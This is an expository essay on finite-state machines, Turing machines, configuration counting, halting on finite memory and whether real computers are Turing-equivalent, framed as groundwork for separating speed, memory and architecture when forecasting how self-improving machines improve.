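# Finite memory, Turing machines, and separating speed from architecture in the analysis of self-improving machines

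## The question and the machine models it uses

A mathematical model of a computer includes only what matters for a proof. Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) introduced the best known such model, the Turing machine, which has a control unit with finitely many rules and a tape that can always get longer. Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite-state machine, but computer scientists usually analyse it as a Turing machine. Arguments about self-improving machines (machines that design their own successors) often simplify further by treating a faster machine as the same machine running at a higher speed.

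Suppose a laptop with 8 gigabytes of working memory takes sixty seconds to sort a list of names. The model that replaces it ten years later has 32 gigabytes and sorts the same list with the same program in twelve seconds. Can both count as Turing machines, even though each would run out of memory on a long enough list? And is the new laptop just the old one made five times faster, so that every other job will also take a fifth of the time? A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other, and neither can be answered clearly until its terms are defined.

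### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed, finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. In the textbook chapter *Machines with Memory*, Savage specifies one by an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a finite set of states Q, a next-state function δ, an output function λ, an initial state, and a set of final states. At each step, the machine reads one letter σ and moves from its current state q to the state δ(q, σ). While in state q, it outputs the letter λ(q). It accepts a string if the last state it enters is a final state.

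A finite-state machine need not be electronic. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. The positions are the states, the lever is the input and the lamp is the output. Strictly, Turing adds, no machine jumps from state to state, because everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes we can ignore them. So even the finite-state machine is an idealisation, though a mild one.

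Savage's first example is a parity checker. It reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. Two states are enough:

| Present state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (initial) | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd (final) | Odd | Even | 1 |

On the string 1011, the machine goes from Even to Odd, stays at Odd, returns to Even and ends at Odd. It accepts, which is correct because the string contains three 1s. The same two states would be enough for a string of a million letters, because the machine only keeps track of whether the count so far is odd. A lecture from the University of Washington (2010) contrasts this with the method most people would think of, which is to count all the 1s and then check whether the total is even. That method works, but it is not a finite-state machine, because a running total can outgrow any number of states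 fixed in advance.

For some tasks no such trick exists. Suppose the input is a block of a's followed by a block of b's, and the machine must accept only if the blocks are equally long, as in ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, without limit. Teaching slides from MIT explain that every finite-state machine fails at this task because it would have to remember exactly how many a's it had read to compare them with the b's, and that number has no upper bound.

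A laptop is also a finite-state machine, since its fixed memory can hold only finitely many different contents. Savage makes the same point about computers in general, noting that the number of memory locations is bounded "as is always so in practice".

### Turing machines and configurations

A Turing machine is a finite control that reads and writes symbols on a tape that can always be extended. Turing reached the design in 1936 by thinking about a person who calculates with pencil and paper. The person's memory is limited, so the control has a finite number of conditions, now called states. The person writes everything else on the paper, which Turing replaced with a tape divided into squares. Each square has room for one symbol, and the control reads one square at a time.

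At each step, the control looks up its current state and the symbol on the scanned square in a finite table. The table entry gives the symbol to write there, the direction to move one square, and the next state. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the table is a function δ from pairs (state, symbol) to triples (symbol, left or right, state).

A Turing machine's tape is endless, but at any moment the machine has used only a finite part of it. Turing remarked in 1950 that one can imagine more and more store "being added as required". The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that Turing set no limit on paper or time because he wanted to know what a fixed set of rules can compute at all. A limit would have ruled out some functions merely because the paper or time ran out.

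A machine with a tape can easily match a's against b's. The machine below writes X over an a, moves right to the nearest b, writes Y over it, then moves back and repeats. When no a is left, it checks that no b is left either.

| State | reads a | reads b | reads X | reads Y | reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | write X, right, Seek | reject | reject | right, Check | reject |
| Seek | right, Seek | write Y, left, Return | reject | right, Seek | reject |
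| Return | left, Return | reject | right, Start | left, Return | reject |
| Check | reject | reject | reject | right, Check | accept |

Given aabb, the machine accepts at the thirteenth step. Given aab, it crosses off the second a, searches for a b, reaches the blank at the end of the input and rejects. The table has four rows however long the input is, and only the amount of tape in use grows.

To stop this machine mid-run and restart it later, one would have to record three things: the state of the control, the symbols on the tape, and the position of the head. Together they form the machine's configuration, which determines the rest of the run. After three steps on aabb, the tape holds XaYb, the head is on the second square, and the state is Return.

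The state and the scanned symbol alone do not determine the rest of the run. In the run on aabb, the machine is in the state Seek with a b under the head at both step three and step eight. It does the same thing both times, but ten more steps follow the first and five follow the second, because the rest of the tape differs. Turing (1936) used "configuration" for the state and scanned symbol, and "complete configuration" for the state, head position and entire tape, so older texts can confuse a reader. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) uses "configuration" for all three, which is the sense needed for comparing machines.

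A finite-state machine has no tape, so its configuration is just its state. A laptop's configuration includes every bit in its memory and on its disk, and the contents of its processor.

### Universal machines

The matching machine does one job, but a universal machine can carry out the computation of any Turing machine when given its description. Turing's construction uses the fact that a table of rules is itself text. He turned each rule into a short string of letters, joined the strings into what he called a standard description, and designed a single machine that prints the same sequence as the machine described when that description is at the start of its tape.

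Arora and Barak describe a tidier version with several tapes. One tape holds a copy of the imitated machine's tape, another holds its table, and a third holds its current state. For each step, the universal machine searches the table for the entry that matches the state and the scanned symbol, then does what the entry prescribes. The universal machine can encode a large alphabet in a small one, so its own alphabet and number of states stay fixed even when the imitated machine has far more of both. Given the four-row table above, suitably encoded, and the input aabb, it accepts.

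Turing drew the practical consequence in 1950 that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job, since one computer with the right program can do them all. In this sense all digital computers are equivalent. Given enough storage, they can reach the same results, though they may differ in how they do so and how long they take.

### Order of growth and constant factors

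Theorists measure running time in steps. Arora and Barak define it as a function T(n), the largest number of basic operations a method needs on any input of length n. To convert this to seconds, one multiplies the number of steps by the time a particular device takes per step.

Two ideas describe how T(n) behaves. The order of growth is how running time rises with input size when one ignores fixed multipliers. A constant factor is such a multiplier, the same for every input size. Suppose one method takes 100n steps and another takes n²:

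| Input size n | 100n steps | n² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The n² method is faster below n = 100. The two methods take equal time at n = 100, and beyond that the 100n method is faster, with a lead that grows without limit. Running the n² method on a computer ten times faster moves the crossing point from 100 to 1,000, but no constant speedup, however large, can remove it.

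In the standard notation, a function f is O(g), read "big-oh of g", if there is a constant c such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every sufficiently large n. By this definition, 100n is O(n²), but n² is not O(n). The matching machine takes 2n² + 2n + 1 steps on n a's followed by n b's, which gives the thirteen steps for aabb. At n = 1,000 the total is 2,002,001, of which the squared term accounts for 2,000,000. The machine's order of growth is therefore n², and the 2 in front of n² is a constant factor.

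A quicker clock is only one of many sources of constant factors. Arora and Barak give the example of addition, which takes about three times as many operations if the basic operation adds single binary digits rather than decimal ones. The decimal method needs fewer operations because each one does more, not because each one is quicker.

The notation can also hide large differences between functions. In another of Arora and Barak's examples, the function rises with n until it reaches a million and then stays flat, and the definition puts it in the same class as a function that always equals 1. They therefore warn that the Turing machine is a poor guide for someone whose program must finish within a fraction of a second on the latest PC.

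### Speed, memory and architecture

"A better computer" can mean at least three things. Turing distinguished some of them in 1950, when he asked whether one particular digital computer could pass for a human in written conversation. He allowed it adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program. He did not ask for a different kind of computer, because universality made that unnecessary for his purpose.

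More speed means more steps per second, with the steps unchanged. If the new laptop differs from the old one only in speed, it passes through the same configurations in the same order, five times as quickly. The speed factor between two machines is the ratio of their running times on the same task, and here it would be five on every task.

A machine with more memory can store more symbols. Turing measured memory capacity by the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, which amounts to counting bits, and put the Manchester computer of his day at about 165,000 bits. Extra memory lets a machine finish jobs it would otherwise have to abandon, but it doesn't necessarily make any single step faster.

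Machines differ in architecture when they have different operations, arrange their memory differently, or connect their parts differently. Turing observed that some machines could multiply two ten-digit numbers as a single operation, while others could do little more at a time than write down a 0. Savage's random-access machine, a model much closer to a laptop, reaches any word of its memory in one unit of time, whereas a Turing machine's head has to move there square by square. The algorithm is separate from the architecture unless someone expressly counts it as part of it, and in the laptop case it stays fixed because both machines run the same program.

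Giving the matching machine a second tape shows how a change of architecture can differ from a gain in speed. The new machine copies the a's onto the second tape as it reads them, then moves back along the copy by one square for each b. It accepts if the copy and the b's run out together. This takes about 2n steps. With ten a's and ten b's, the one-tape machine takes 221 steps and the two-tape machine about 20, a ratio of eleven. With a thousand of each, the ratio is about a thousand, so no single speed factor relates the two machines. The algorithm changes along with the architecture here, because the second tape makes a better method possible. Arora and Barak report the same pattern for palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. A machine with separate input, work and output tapes can recognise them in fewer than 3n steps, while a machine with a single tape needs a number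 of steps of order n².

All three kinds of change could explain the laptop's drop from sixty seconds to twelve. The new processor may take the same steps five times as fast. Or the list may have been too big for the old laptop's 8 gigabytes of memory, so the laptop spent most of the minute moving pieces of it to and from the disk. Or the new laptop may have several processors that sort parts of the list at the same time. Timing both laptops on a shorter list would distinguish these cases. A gain from speed would still be fivefold, a gain from memory would vanish once the list fitted into 8 gigabytes, and a gain from extra processors would depend on how well the smaller job divides.

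This matters to forecasters because a claim about how fast successors improve depends on whether speed, memory or architecture changes. If each generation is only faster, a forecaster can measure the speedup on one task, apply it to all the others and compound it over generations. If memory or architecture also changes, a factor measured on one task may be badly wrong for the next.

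## Why a computer with fixed memory is a finite-state machine

A computer with fixed memory has only finitely many configurations, which makes it a finite-state machine with whole configurations as its states. A short proof shows that, without outside input, such a computer must eventually halt or repeat itself. The proof's practical value depends on the number of configurations, which is usually enormous.

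### Counting configurations

Suppose a device's entire configuration consists of b bits. Each bit has two possible values, so the device has at most 2^b configurations.

Now start the device and give it no further input. Assume that it is deterministic, so that each configuration has exactly one successor, except for halting configurations, which have none. Then the device must either halt or repeat a configuration within 2^b steps:

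1. If the device is still running after 2^b steps, it has passed through 2^b + 1 configurations, counting the one it started in.
2. Only 2^b different configurations exist, so at least two of those it passed through are identical.
3. Identical configurations have identical successors, and so do those successors in turn. Whatever the device did between the two, it will do again, for ever.

Step 2 uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. The user β-redex gives essentially the same proof in a comment on Noosphere89's *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong.

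For example, a three-bit device might hold a whole number from 0 to 7 and, at each step, square it, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 8. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, then 2, then 5. Since 5² + 1 is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, it returns to 2 and alternates between 2 and 5 from then on. The proof guarantees a repeat within eight steps, and this device repeats a number after four.

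The same reasoning applies to a Turing machine confined to s squares of tape, if we treat any attempt to leave them as a halt. Its control can be in any of q states, its head on any of s squares, and each square can hold any of k symbols, so there are q × s × k^s possible configurations. The matching machine, which checks a block of a's against a block of b's, has four states and five symbols (a, b, X, Y and blank). On the input aabb it uses five squares, so the limit is 4 × 5 × 5^5, or 62,500 configurations, though the actual run takes thirteen steps.

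If s stays the same for every input, the confined machine is a single finite-state machine. If s grows with the length of the input, the number of possible states is finite for each length, but no finite number is enough for all lengths.

The counts grow very quickly with memory. The table gives the time a device would need to pass through every configuration once, at a billion steps a second:

| Bits of state | Configurations | Time to visit them all |
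|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 billionths of a second |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 128 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |
| 8,192 (1 KiB) | about 10^2466 | about 3 × 10^2449 years |

A plain counter reaches these limits because it goes through every value before it returns to zero. At a billion steps a second, a 64-bit counter takes about 585 years to do so.

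### Deciding whether a finite machine halts

The proof also shows that running a given finite machine for 2^b steps is enough to determine whether it will ever halt. If it hasn't halted by then, it has repeated a configuration and never will.

No program can determine, for every Turing machine with unlimited tape, whether that machine halts. Suppose that a program H could always determine whether another program halts. Someone could then write a program G that runs H on G's own text, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "loops". H is wrong about G in both cases, so H cannot exist.

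With finite memory, the contradiction shows that a general checker needs more memory than the machines it checks. G contains all of H plus a few instructions and the space to hold its own text, so G needs somewhat more memory than H. H can therefore be right about every machine sufficiently smaller than itself, but not about every machine up to the size of G.

Checking a machine with b bits of memory takes about 2b bits of extra memory, with b bits for a working copy of the machine and about b to count the steps. A few kilobytes would be enough to check a 1 KiB machine, but the check could take 3 × 10^2449 years.

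A better method avoids some of the waiting by running two copies of the machine, one taking two steps for each step of the other. It stops when either copy halts or when both are in the same configuration. On the three-bit device, the copies are both at the number 2 after the slower one has taken two steps. The method works well when a loop begins early and is short, but checking a 64-bit counter would still take centuries.

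Programmers' usual proofs that a program halts don't depend on how many configurations the machine has. For example, a loop must end if each pass subtracts 1 from a positive whole number and the loop stops at zero. This proof also works on a machine with unlimited memory.

### Matching letters with a fixed memory

The pigeonhole principle also explains why no finite-state machine can check whether a string of a's is followed by the same number of b's, however long the string. A machine with N states can be run from its start state on each string of one to N + 1 a's. There are more strings than states, so two of the strings, with i and j a's, must leave the machine in the same state. It will treat them alike from then on, so if each is followed by i b's, it will accept both or reject both. It should accept only the first, so it gets at least one wrong.

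A machine with a three-bit counter that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b fails in this way. After nine a's the counter has wrapped round to 1, the same value it holds after a single a, so the machine accepts nine a's followed by one b.

With more memory, a computer can process a longer input before making this mistake. Each extra bit doubles a counter's range, so a 64-bit counter that counts a billion letters a second wouldn't wrap around to zero for 585 years. Every real computer still fails at this task beyond some input length, but the limit is too high to matter to its users.

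Other tasks need much more memory. Suppose the machine reads a string of a's and b's once, from left to right, and must decide whether it is a palindrome. After reading the first n letters, it must be in a different configuration for each of the 2^n possible beginnings, because a different ending completes each one. A machine with b bits therefore fails once the first half is longer than b letters. With 1 KiB of memory, it fails when the first half reaches 8,193 letters, or about three pages of print. The same amount of memory could count matching a's and b's up to roughly 10^2466. Whether a memory limit matters therefore depends on how much the task requires the machine to store.

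Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, give the general rule, which they simplified from a theorem by A. Nerode. Two strings are equivalent if every possible continuation puts both in the set the machine should accept or leaves both outside it. A finite automaton (another name for a finite-state machine) can recognise the set exactly when all strings fall into finitely many classes of equivalent strings. In the matching task, strings of a's of different lengths are all in different classes, so there are infinitely many classes. Minsky and Papert (1966), in *Unrecognizable Sets of Numbers*, found a different test for sets of whole numbers written in binary. If a finite-state machine can recognise such a set, the number of members below n can grow only in tightly restricted ways as n rises, and many important sets don't meet these restrictions.

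### Input, chance and outside storage

The halt-or-repeat proof assumed a deterministic device left to itself, and most computers are neither isolated nor free of noise.

A computer that keeps receiving input need not fall into a loop. The two-state parity checker, which reports whether it has read an odd number of 1s, returns to the state Even repeatedly, but what it does next depends on the next digit. An irregular input can therefore produce an output that never settles into a pattern. If the input repeats every p letters, a weaker form of the earlier result holds. A device with N configurations has at most N × p combinations of configuration and place in the pattern, so it must begin to repeat within that many steps. For arbitrary input, finite memory limits how many histories the device can distinguish, and the matching argument relied on this limit.

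The proof assumed that each configuration has only one successor, which isn't true of a machine that takes random steps. For example, a device that flips a coin every second and halts at the first head returns to its starting configuration after each tail, but it can still halt on the next flip. The chance that it is still running after twenty flips is about one in a million. If the probabilities of moving between configurations never change, we can still decide whether a device halts with probability 1. We draw an arrow from each configuration to every configuration that might follow it. The device halts with probability 1 exactly when every configuration it can reach has a path to a halting one.

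Most programs that use "random" numbers calculate each one deterministically from a stored value. That value is part of the configuration, so the original proof applies. Noise that flips a bit in memory makes a device unpredictable, but it only moves the device from one of the 2^b configurations to another.

Rabin and Scott studied a different kind of nondeterministic machine, which can have several permitted moves at each step and accepts an input if any sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. They proved that deterministic finite automata can recognise exactly the same sets of inputs. A deterministic automaton can do this by tracking every state the nondeterministic machine might be in, although it may need up to 2^r states to replace a machine with r states.

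Mistakes in counting are most likely with external storage. If a device can write to a disk and later read it back, the disk's contents affect its behaviour and belong to its configuration. If they were left out, the matching machine would seem to be in a loop as soon as its control returned to an earlier state. A 1957 definition by the logician John Myhill, quoted in *Myhill, Church and Others*, avoids this problem by treating each square of a Turing machine's tape as a component of the machine.

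Counted this way, a laptop with 8 gigabytes of working memory and a one-terabyte disk has about eight trillion bits of state, and a remote server that stores its files adds more. The same count works for a language model that has a finite context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and saves notes to a file. If a computer's owner could keep adding disks without limit, b would not be fixed and the proof would not apply. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, jbash objects that real processors don't permit this. A program for the 6502, an early microprocessor, can't use more than 64 KiB of memory, and a chip with a tape reader attached would still have a finite amount of tape.

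Storage that the device can read but never change has to be treated differently. Rabin and Scott allowed an automaton to move back and forth over its input tape and found, to their surprise, that it could recognise no more than a machine that reads the tape once. The one-way machine can keep a summary of the part already read. For each state in which the two-way machine might re-enter that part, the summary records the state in which it would leave, or that it would never leave. A two-way machine with q states has at most (q + 1)^(q + 1) such summaries, so a finite memory is enough.

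The result doesn't extend to two tapes. Rabin and Scott report that if a machine can move back and forth over both, no general method can determine whether it accepts anything. Although the machine writes nothing, the positions of its two heads can serve as a kind of memory, and because the tapes can be any length, that memory has no fixed limit. For any particular pair of tapes, the number of positions is finite, so the configuration count applies again.

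### Physical limits on memory

The designer's description of a chip as b bits works in ordinary use, even if the chip's continuously varying voltages give it infinitely many physical states. The voltages between those that represent 0 and 1 matter as little as the positions of a light switch between on and off. Physics also gives a reason to doubt that continuous voltages could provide unlimited storage. In 1981, Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information, and in 2000 Seth Lloyd applied limits of this kind to computers. If they are right, no design could store unlimited information in a box of fixed size and energy.

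β-redex makes a cruder estimate. Common figures put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80. With one bit per atom, that would allow 10^80 bits, and storing several bits in each atom would only multiply the total by some fixed number. Noosphere89 thinks that access to unlimited atoms may be possible, and in any case applies the term "Turing-equivalent" to programs rather than to devices of a given size. A laptop that already exists has the memory it has, however, so the configuration count holds for it whatever the answer about the universe.

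### Finite automata as models of actual computers

In 1957, when Rabin and Scott did most of their work on finite automata, many people already took the Turing machine as the abstract prototype of the digital computer. Rabin and Scott reported a growing feeling among researchers that it was "too general to serve as an accurate model of actual computers". They wrote that even for simple calculations, nobody can give an upper limit in advance on how much tape a Turing machine will need. They thought a machine with a finite number of states was closer to the idea of a physical machine. They conceded that finite automata can do less, but said that few of the functions that only a Turing machine can compute come up in practice.

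That last claim is hard to accept as it stands, because matching a's against b's is an ordinary task that no finite automaton can do for every length. The better defence of their model is that real inputs have limited lengths, and a large enough finite machine can handle those.

Myhill was more cautious. He considered finite automata a fairly good idealisation of combination locks and cash registers, but a less good one of digital computers and dial telephones.

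Rabin and Scott also remarked that a real machine might have billions of internal states, but that only the finiteness of the number mattered for the theory. "Billions" was a great understatement, since 33 bits are enough for more than eight billion states, and the Manchester computer of 1950 already had thousands of times as many bits. The understatement did not affect their theory. For example, they proved that a general method can determine whether two automata accept exactly the same strings, and the proof requires only that the number of states be finite.

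Marvin Minsky thought that the number of states mattered a great deal. His textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) calls finite-state machines "highly idealized", in a passage reproduced in Shores's *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory* (2009). Minsky valued the idealisation because a finite machine can be described completely and exactly, which is much harder when position, momentum and friction vary smoothly. He also stated that a finite-state machine left to itself eventually falls into a periodic pattern, whose length cannot exceed the machine's number of states.

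Minsky then cautioned that arguments resting mainly on the finiteness of the state diagram "may not carry a great deal of significance". He imagined a computer with a million two-state parts, which would have 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about three hundred thousand digits. Even if the machine ran at the frequency of cosmic rays, he wrote, the time galaxies take to evolve would be negligible compared with the time for one cycle through these configurations.

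A million bits is 125 kilobytes, and the 8-gigabyte laptop has 64,000 times as much working memory. Someone can prove from the number of configurations alone that a program on the laptop will halt or repeat a configuration, but the laptop may wear out long before either happens.

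## When an unlimited-memory model fits a limited-memory computer

A laptop is a finite-state machine, but that fact rarely helps predict what it will do. Programmers reason as if its memory had no limit, and their conclusions are usually correct. In the comments on Noosphere89's post, β-redex gave the halt-or-repeat proof and also asked why Turing machines, which exist only in theory, are such useful models of real computers. Part of the answer is what the tape represents.

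### What the tape idealises

Turing's 1936 definition doesn't specify the tape's length or call it infinite. Later accounts often call it infinite; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, describes it as "one-way infinite".

Turing's text rules out a tape of fixed length. He wanted machines that print the digits of a number forever, and he let them erase only their rough notes, so the digits would eventually fill any tape of fixed length. He also warned that a description of a machine's complete configuration would not be finite if it included a letter for every blank square, which is true only if there are infinitely many blank squares.

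A machine can print forever with little memory. Turing's first example prints 010101… and never moves back, so a device with two bits of memory and a printer could do the same. His second example prints 001011011101111…, in which each block of 1s is one longer than the last. To print a new block, the machine goes back over the previous one and marks its 1s to keep its place. No deterministic device with fixed memory and no input could print this sequence, because it would eventually repeat itself and the sequence never becomes periodic.

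Turing allowed only finitely many symbols and control states because, if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike for a human calculator to tell apart. He thought the limit on states had little effect on what could be computed, since a person can write more on the paper instead of holding a more complicated state in mind.

A machine that starts on an input of n letters and takes t steps has used at most n + t squares. Noosphere89's post quotes an essay from the website Life Is Computation, which points out that one can define the machine with a finite tape that grows whenever the head reaches the end. This doesn't change any run, because a new square is blank when the head reaches it, just as it would be if it had been there from the start. The model requires only that the machine's description set no limit on how many squares can be added.

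### Devices, programs and the word "Turing-equivalent"

The essay also claims that an ordinary computer is Turing-equivalent, meaning it can compute whatever a Turing machine can. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) gives a scholarly version of the idea while exploring whether living cells might contain a universal computer. Akhlaghpour uses "descriptor" for whatever determines which problem a system solves, such as a program's instructions or a neural network's connections and weights. Physics may limit a universal computer's memory, but the descriptor must not.

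Suppose a program checks whether parentheses balance, using a counter that can take up more memory as the count grows. If someone adds memory, the same program can handle deeper nesting. A finite-state machine for the same job has a highest count built into its table, so someone must write a new table to go beyond it. Noosphere89 answered β-redex's question by saying that Turing machines are useful models because the code doesn't have to change when the memory grows.

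The essay's best argument compares Turing machines with finite-state machines. Akhlaghpour gives the example of a finite-state machine that finds the remainder when a number is divided by 7, however many digits the number has. Any physical version would run out of energy or wear out before it finished a long enough number, yet nobody concludes that finite-state machines are impossible to build. Akhlaghpour reasons that if we overlook limited energy for finite-state machines, we should also overlook limited memory for Turing machines.

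jbash, another commenter on Noosphere89's post, replied that every definition of a Turing machine lets a program run without worrying about the end of the tape, and that no physical device does. The definition by the logician Solomon Feferman, as quoted in *Computational Implementation* (2016), supports jbash. It describes a device that works "without limitation on time or space that might be needed for a computation". jbash accepted that the programming language Lisp is Turing-complete, meaning that its programs can carry out the computation of any Turing machine. But on any real computer, a Lisp program that keeps adding items to a list will eventually crash.

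Noosphere89 came to think the disagreement was basically about definitions, and much of it was. Princeton's teaching notes *5.3 Universality* state that Turing machines "model programs, rather than machines". The essay is right if "Turing-equivalent" describes a program or a design whose memory is left open. If the term describes a physical laptop, jbash is right, and this usage is closer to the standard definition. Both sides expect the laptop to behave the same way.

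jbash's point that a 6502 program can't use more than 64 KiB is factual, however, and it counts against the essay even by the essay's own standard. The processor has a fixed number of address wires, so the limit stays the same however much memory its owner buys, and it belongs to the descriptor. The essay claims that every computable problem has assembly code (instructions written for a particular type of processor) that will work on a computer with more resources. For ordinary memory, this holds only until the addresses run out. With 64-bit addresses, that happens at about 18 billion gigabytes, which is far beyond any laptop but still a limit.

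A program can avoid the address limit by using a tape drive that accepts only the commands read, write, forward and back. The same code then works with a tape of any length, so only the supply of tape limits the program's memory.

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does "Turing-equivalent" describe devices or programs? | A choice of definition |
| Will this program run unchanged on a computer with more memory? | The program and the width of its addresses |
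| Could someone keep adding memory for ever? | Physics |

### Pointer size in the C language

Programs written in C reach much of their data through pointers, values that hold memory addresses. The size of a pointer can differ between C systems, but it must be fixed within each one. A pointer with k bits can distinguish at most 2^k addresses.

Kirner, Zimmermann and Richter (2009), in *On undecidability results of real programming languages*, used this fact to show that halting is decidable for a representative part of C. In their model, the program's global variables and the memory it requests while running have only finitely many possible contents. Only the call stack, which holds a record for each function call that has started but not finished, can grow without limit. This makes the program a pushdown machine, which is a finite-state machine with a stack that it can read and change only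 at the top. An algorithm can decide whether any such machine halts. In full C, a program can also take the address of a function's local variable, so the stack has a limit too.

Krebbers and Wiedijk, in *Subtleties of the ANSI/ISO C standard*, concluded that no version of C that follows the standard can be Turing-complete. Even if function calls can nest without limit, they argued, the variables a program can reach at each depth have only finitely many possible contents. A program whose calls nest deeply enough must therefore repeat an earlier situation, and it will then go on nesting forever. They called this an argument rather than a proof because the C standard is written in English and has no exact mathematical version.

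Krebbers and Wiedijk's conclusion covers only programs that don't read or write files, because a file could serve as the tape. A standard C function reports the current position in a file as a number of fixed size, which suggests that files also have a limit. But they acknowledged that a C system could add its own way to use files of unlimited size.

The pushdown machine also shows that unlimited memory does not by itself make a machine universal. It can match a's against b's in strings of any length by adding an item to the stack for each a and removing one for each b, yet its halting problem is decidable. Akhlaghpour likewise treats expandable memory as necessary but not sufficient for universality. A finite-state machine with two stacks can do everything a Turing machine can, because one stack can hold the tape to the left of the head and the other the tape to the right.

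C comes close to being Turing complete. According to *Is C actually Turing complete*, a question on the Computer Science Stack Exchange, C can reproduce the run of any Turing machine that halts if the pointer size is large enough, but no single size is large enough for all of them.

Engineers who work on embedded computers often need to know the longest time a program can take. Many settle for an estimate that may be too high, and justify this by saying the halting problem is undecidable. Kirner and colleagues replied that this justification fails for C, though they didn't claim exact analysis was practical. With 16-bit addresses and stored values, the memory in their model holds 1,048,576 bits, about as many as the computer Minsky imagined. The amount of computation exact analysis requires is a better reason to settle for an estimate.

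The number of bits in an integer can even determine whether a C program halts. A loop might add 1 to a counter until it reaches 100,000. The loop ends if the counter has 32 bits, but a 16-bit unsigned counter returns to 0 after 65,535, so the loop never ends. Kirner and colleagues therefore allow three answers to whether a C program halts, which are yes, no, and it depends on the platform.

### Which results carry over

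Suppose a run of a Turing machine uses s squares of tape. A computer that follows the same rules and has room for s squares will pass through the same configurations in the same order. Anything true of the run on an unlimited tape is then true of the run on the computer, which is why programmers can use proofs that ignore memory limits.

| Result for Turing machines | What follows for a computer with fixed memory |
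|---|---|
| This program gives the right answer for every input | It gives the right answer whenever the run fits in memory |
| No program computes this function for every input | The computer doesn't either |
| No program can tell whether every other program halts | Someone may still be able to tell whether this computer halts |
| Some program computes this function | The computer may run out of memory first |

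A Turing machine can imitate any finite computer, so no finite computer, whatever its memory or design, can solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. A finite computer can still solve a finite part of such a problem. For example, there are only finitely many programs of up to a hundred letters, so a finite table exists that correctly lists which of them halt on an unlimited tape, and a finite-state machine could look up answers in it. But no general method can fill in such tables for every length.

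A particular computer may be unable to compute a function even though the function is computable. A short program can multiply whole numbers of any length, but two numbers of ten trillion digits won't fit on a one-terabyte disk. jbash thought that a useful sense of "can" has to account for such limits, and gave cryptography as an example. A Turing machine with unlimited time could break most ciphers by trying every key. Cryptographers rely on an attacker being unable to perform enough operations while the secret still matters.

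### Models with limited tape

Space-bounded machines, which are Turing machines allowed only a stated amount of tape, fall between finite-state machines and Turing machines. The amount is often a function of the input's length, n. The best known is the linear bounded automaton, which John Myhill introduced in 1960. It can write only on the squares that its input occupies, with markers to show where the input ends. The machine that matches a's against b's is almost a linear bounded automaton. The only square it visits outside its input is the blank after the last letter, which an end marker could replace.

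Allowing such a machine 3n squares instead of n doesn't let it solve new problems, because a larger alphabet lets one square hold the information of three. The machine is therefore a reasonable model of programs whose memory use grows in proportion to the size of their input.

A linear bounded automaton has finitely many configurations on any given input, so we can decide whether it halts on that input. But no general method can decide whether such a machine accepts at least one input, because that would require a way to solve the halting problem for Turing machines, and the question covers inputs of every length. For any Turing machine started on a blank tape, we can build a linear bounded automaton that accepts only a complete record of that machine's run, from start to halt. The automaton checks the record by comparing each configuration with the next, which takes no extra tape. It accepts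 some input exactly when the Turing machine halts, so a method for deciding whether it accepts anything would also decide whether the Turing machine halts.

The space hierarchy theorem, which Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved in 1965, shows when more tape allows a machine to solve more problems. Let f(n) and g(n) be two amounts of tape for an input of length n, each at least n. Suppose that f(n)/g(n) approaches zero as n grows, and that some machine can mark out g(n) squares using at most a fixed multiple of g(n) squares. Then some problem can be solved with a fixed multiple of g(n) squares but not with any fixed multiple of f(n). For example, some problem is solvable with n² squares but not with 10n, 1,000n or any other fixed multiple of n.

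The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. It uses a machine D, which works as follows:

1. D receives the description of a machine M followed by padding, n letters in all.
2. It marks out g(n) squares and imitates M on this same text within them.
3. If M accepts, D rejects, and if M rejects, D accepts.
4. If M needs more room than D has marked out, or runs for so long that it must be repeating itself, D stops and rejects.

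If M needs only a fixed multiple of f(n) squares, the imitation will fit once the padding is long enough. D will then give a different answer from M on that text, so M cannot solve the problem that D solves.

The theorem compares rates of growth, so it doesn't apply to an upgrade from 8 to 32 gigabytes, which only multiplies the memory by four. It also doesn't guarantee that the newly solvable problem will be useful.

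The pigeonhole principle shows that a machine with fixed memory can do something new if it gains even one state. Suppose a machine reads a string of a's once and must accept it exactly when its length is a multiple of m. It needs m states, because with fewer, two different lengths below m would leave it in the same state. Eight bits of memory give 256 states, which is enough to recognise multiples of 256 but not multiples of 257.

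How much a task benefits from extra memory depends on how fast its memory needs grow with the input. If they grow in proportion to the input, four times the memory allows an input four times as long. If they double with each extra item, the same increase allows only two more items.

### A lower bound for sentences of 610 characters

A result about growth may be of little use for inputs of ordinary size. Suppose a problem takes at least 1.001^n steps. This bound grows exponentially, but it doesn't reach a million until n is about 13,800, while 2^n passes a million at n = 20. Drawing a conclusion about a real computer requires calculating the bound at a particular input length.

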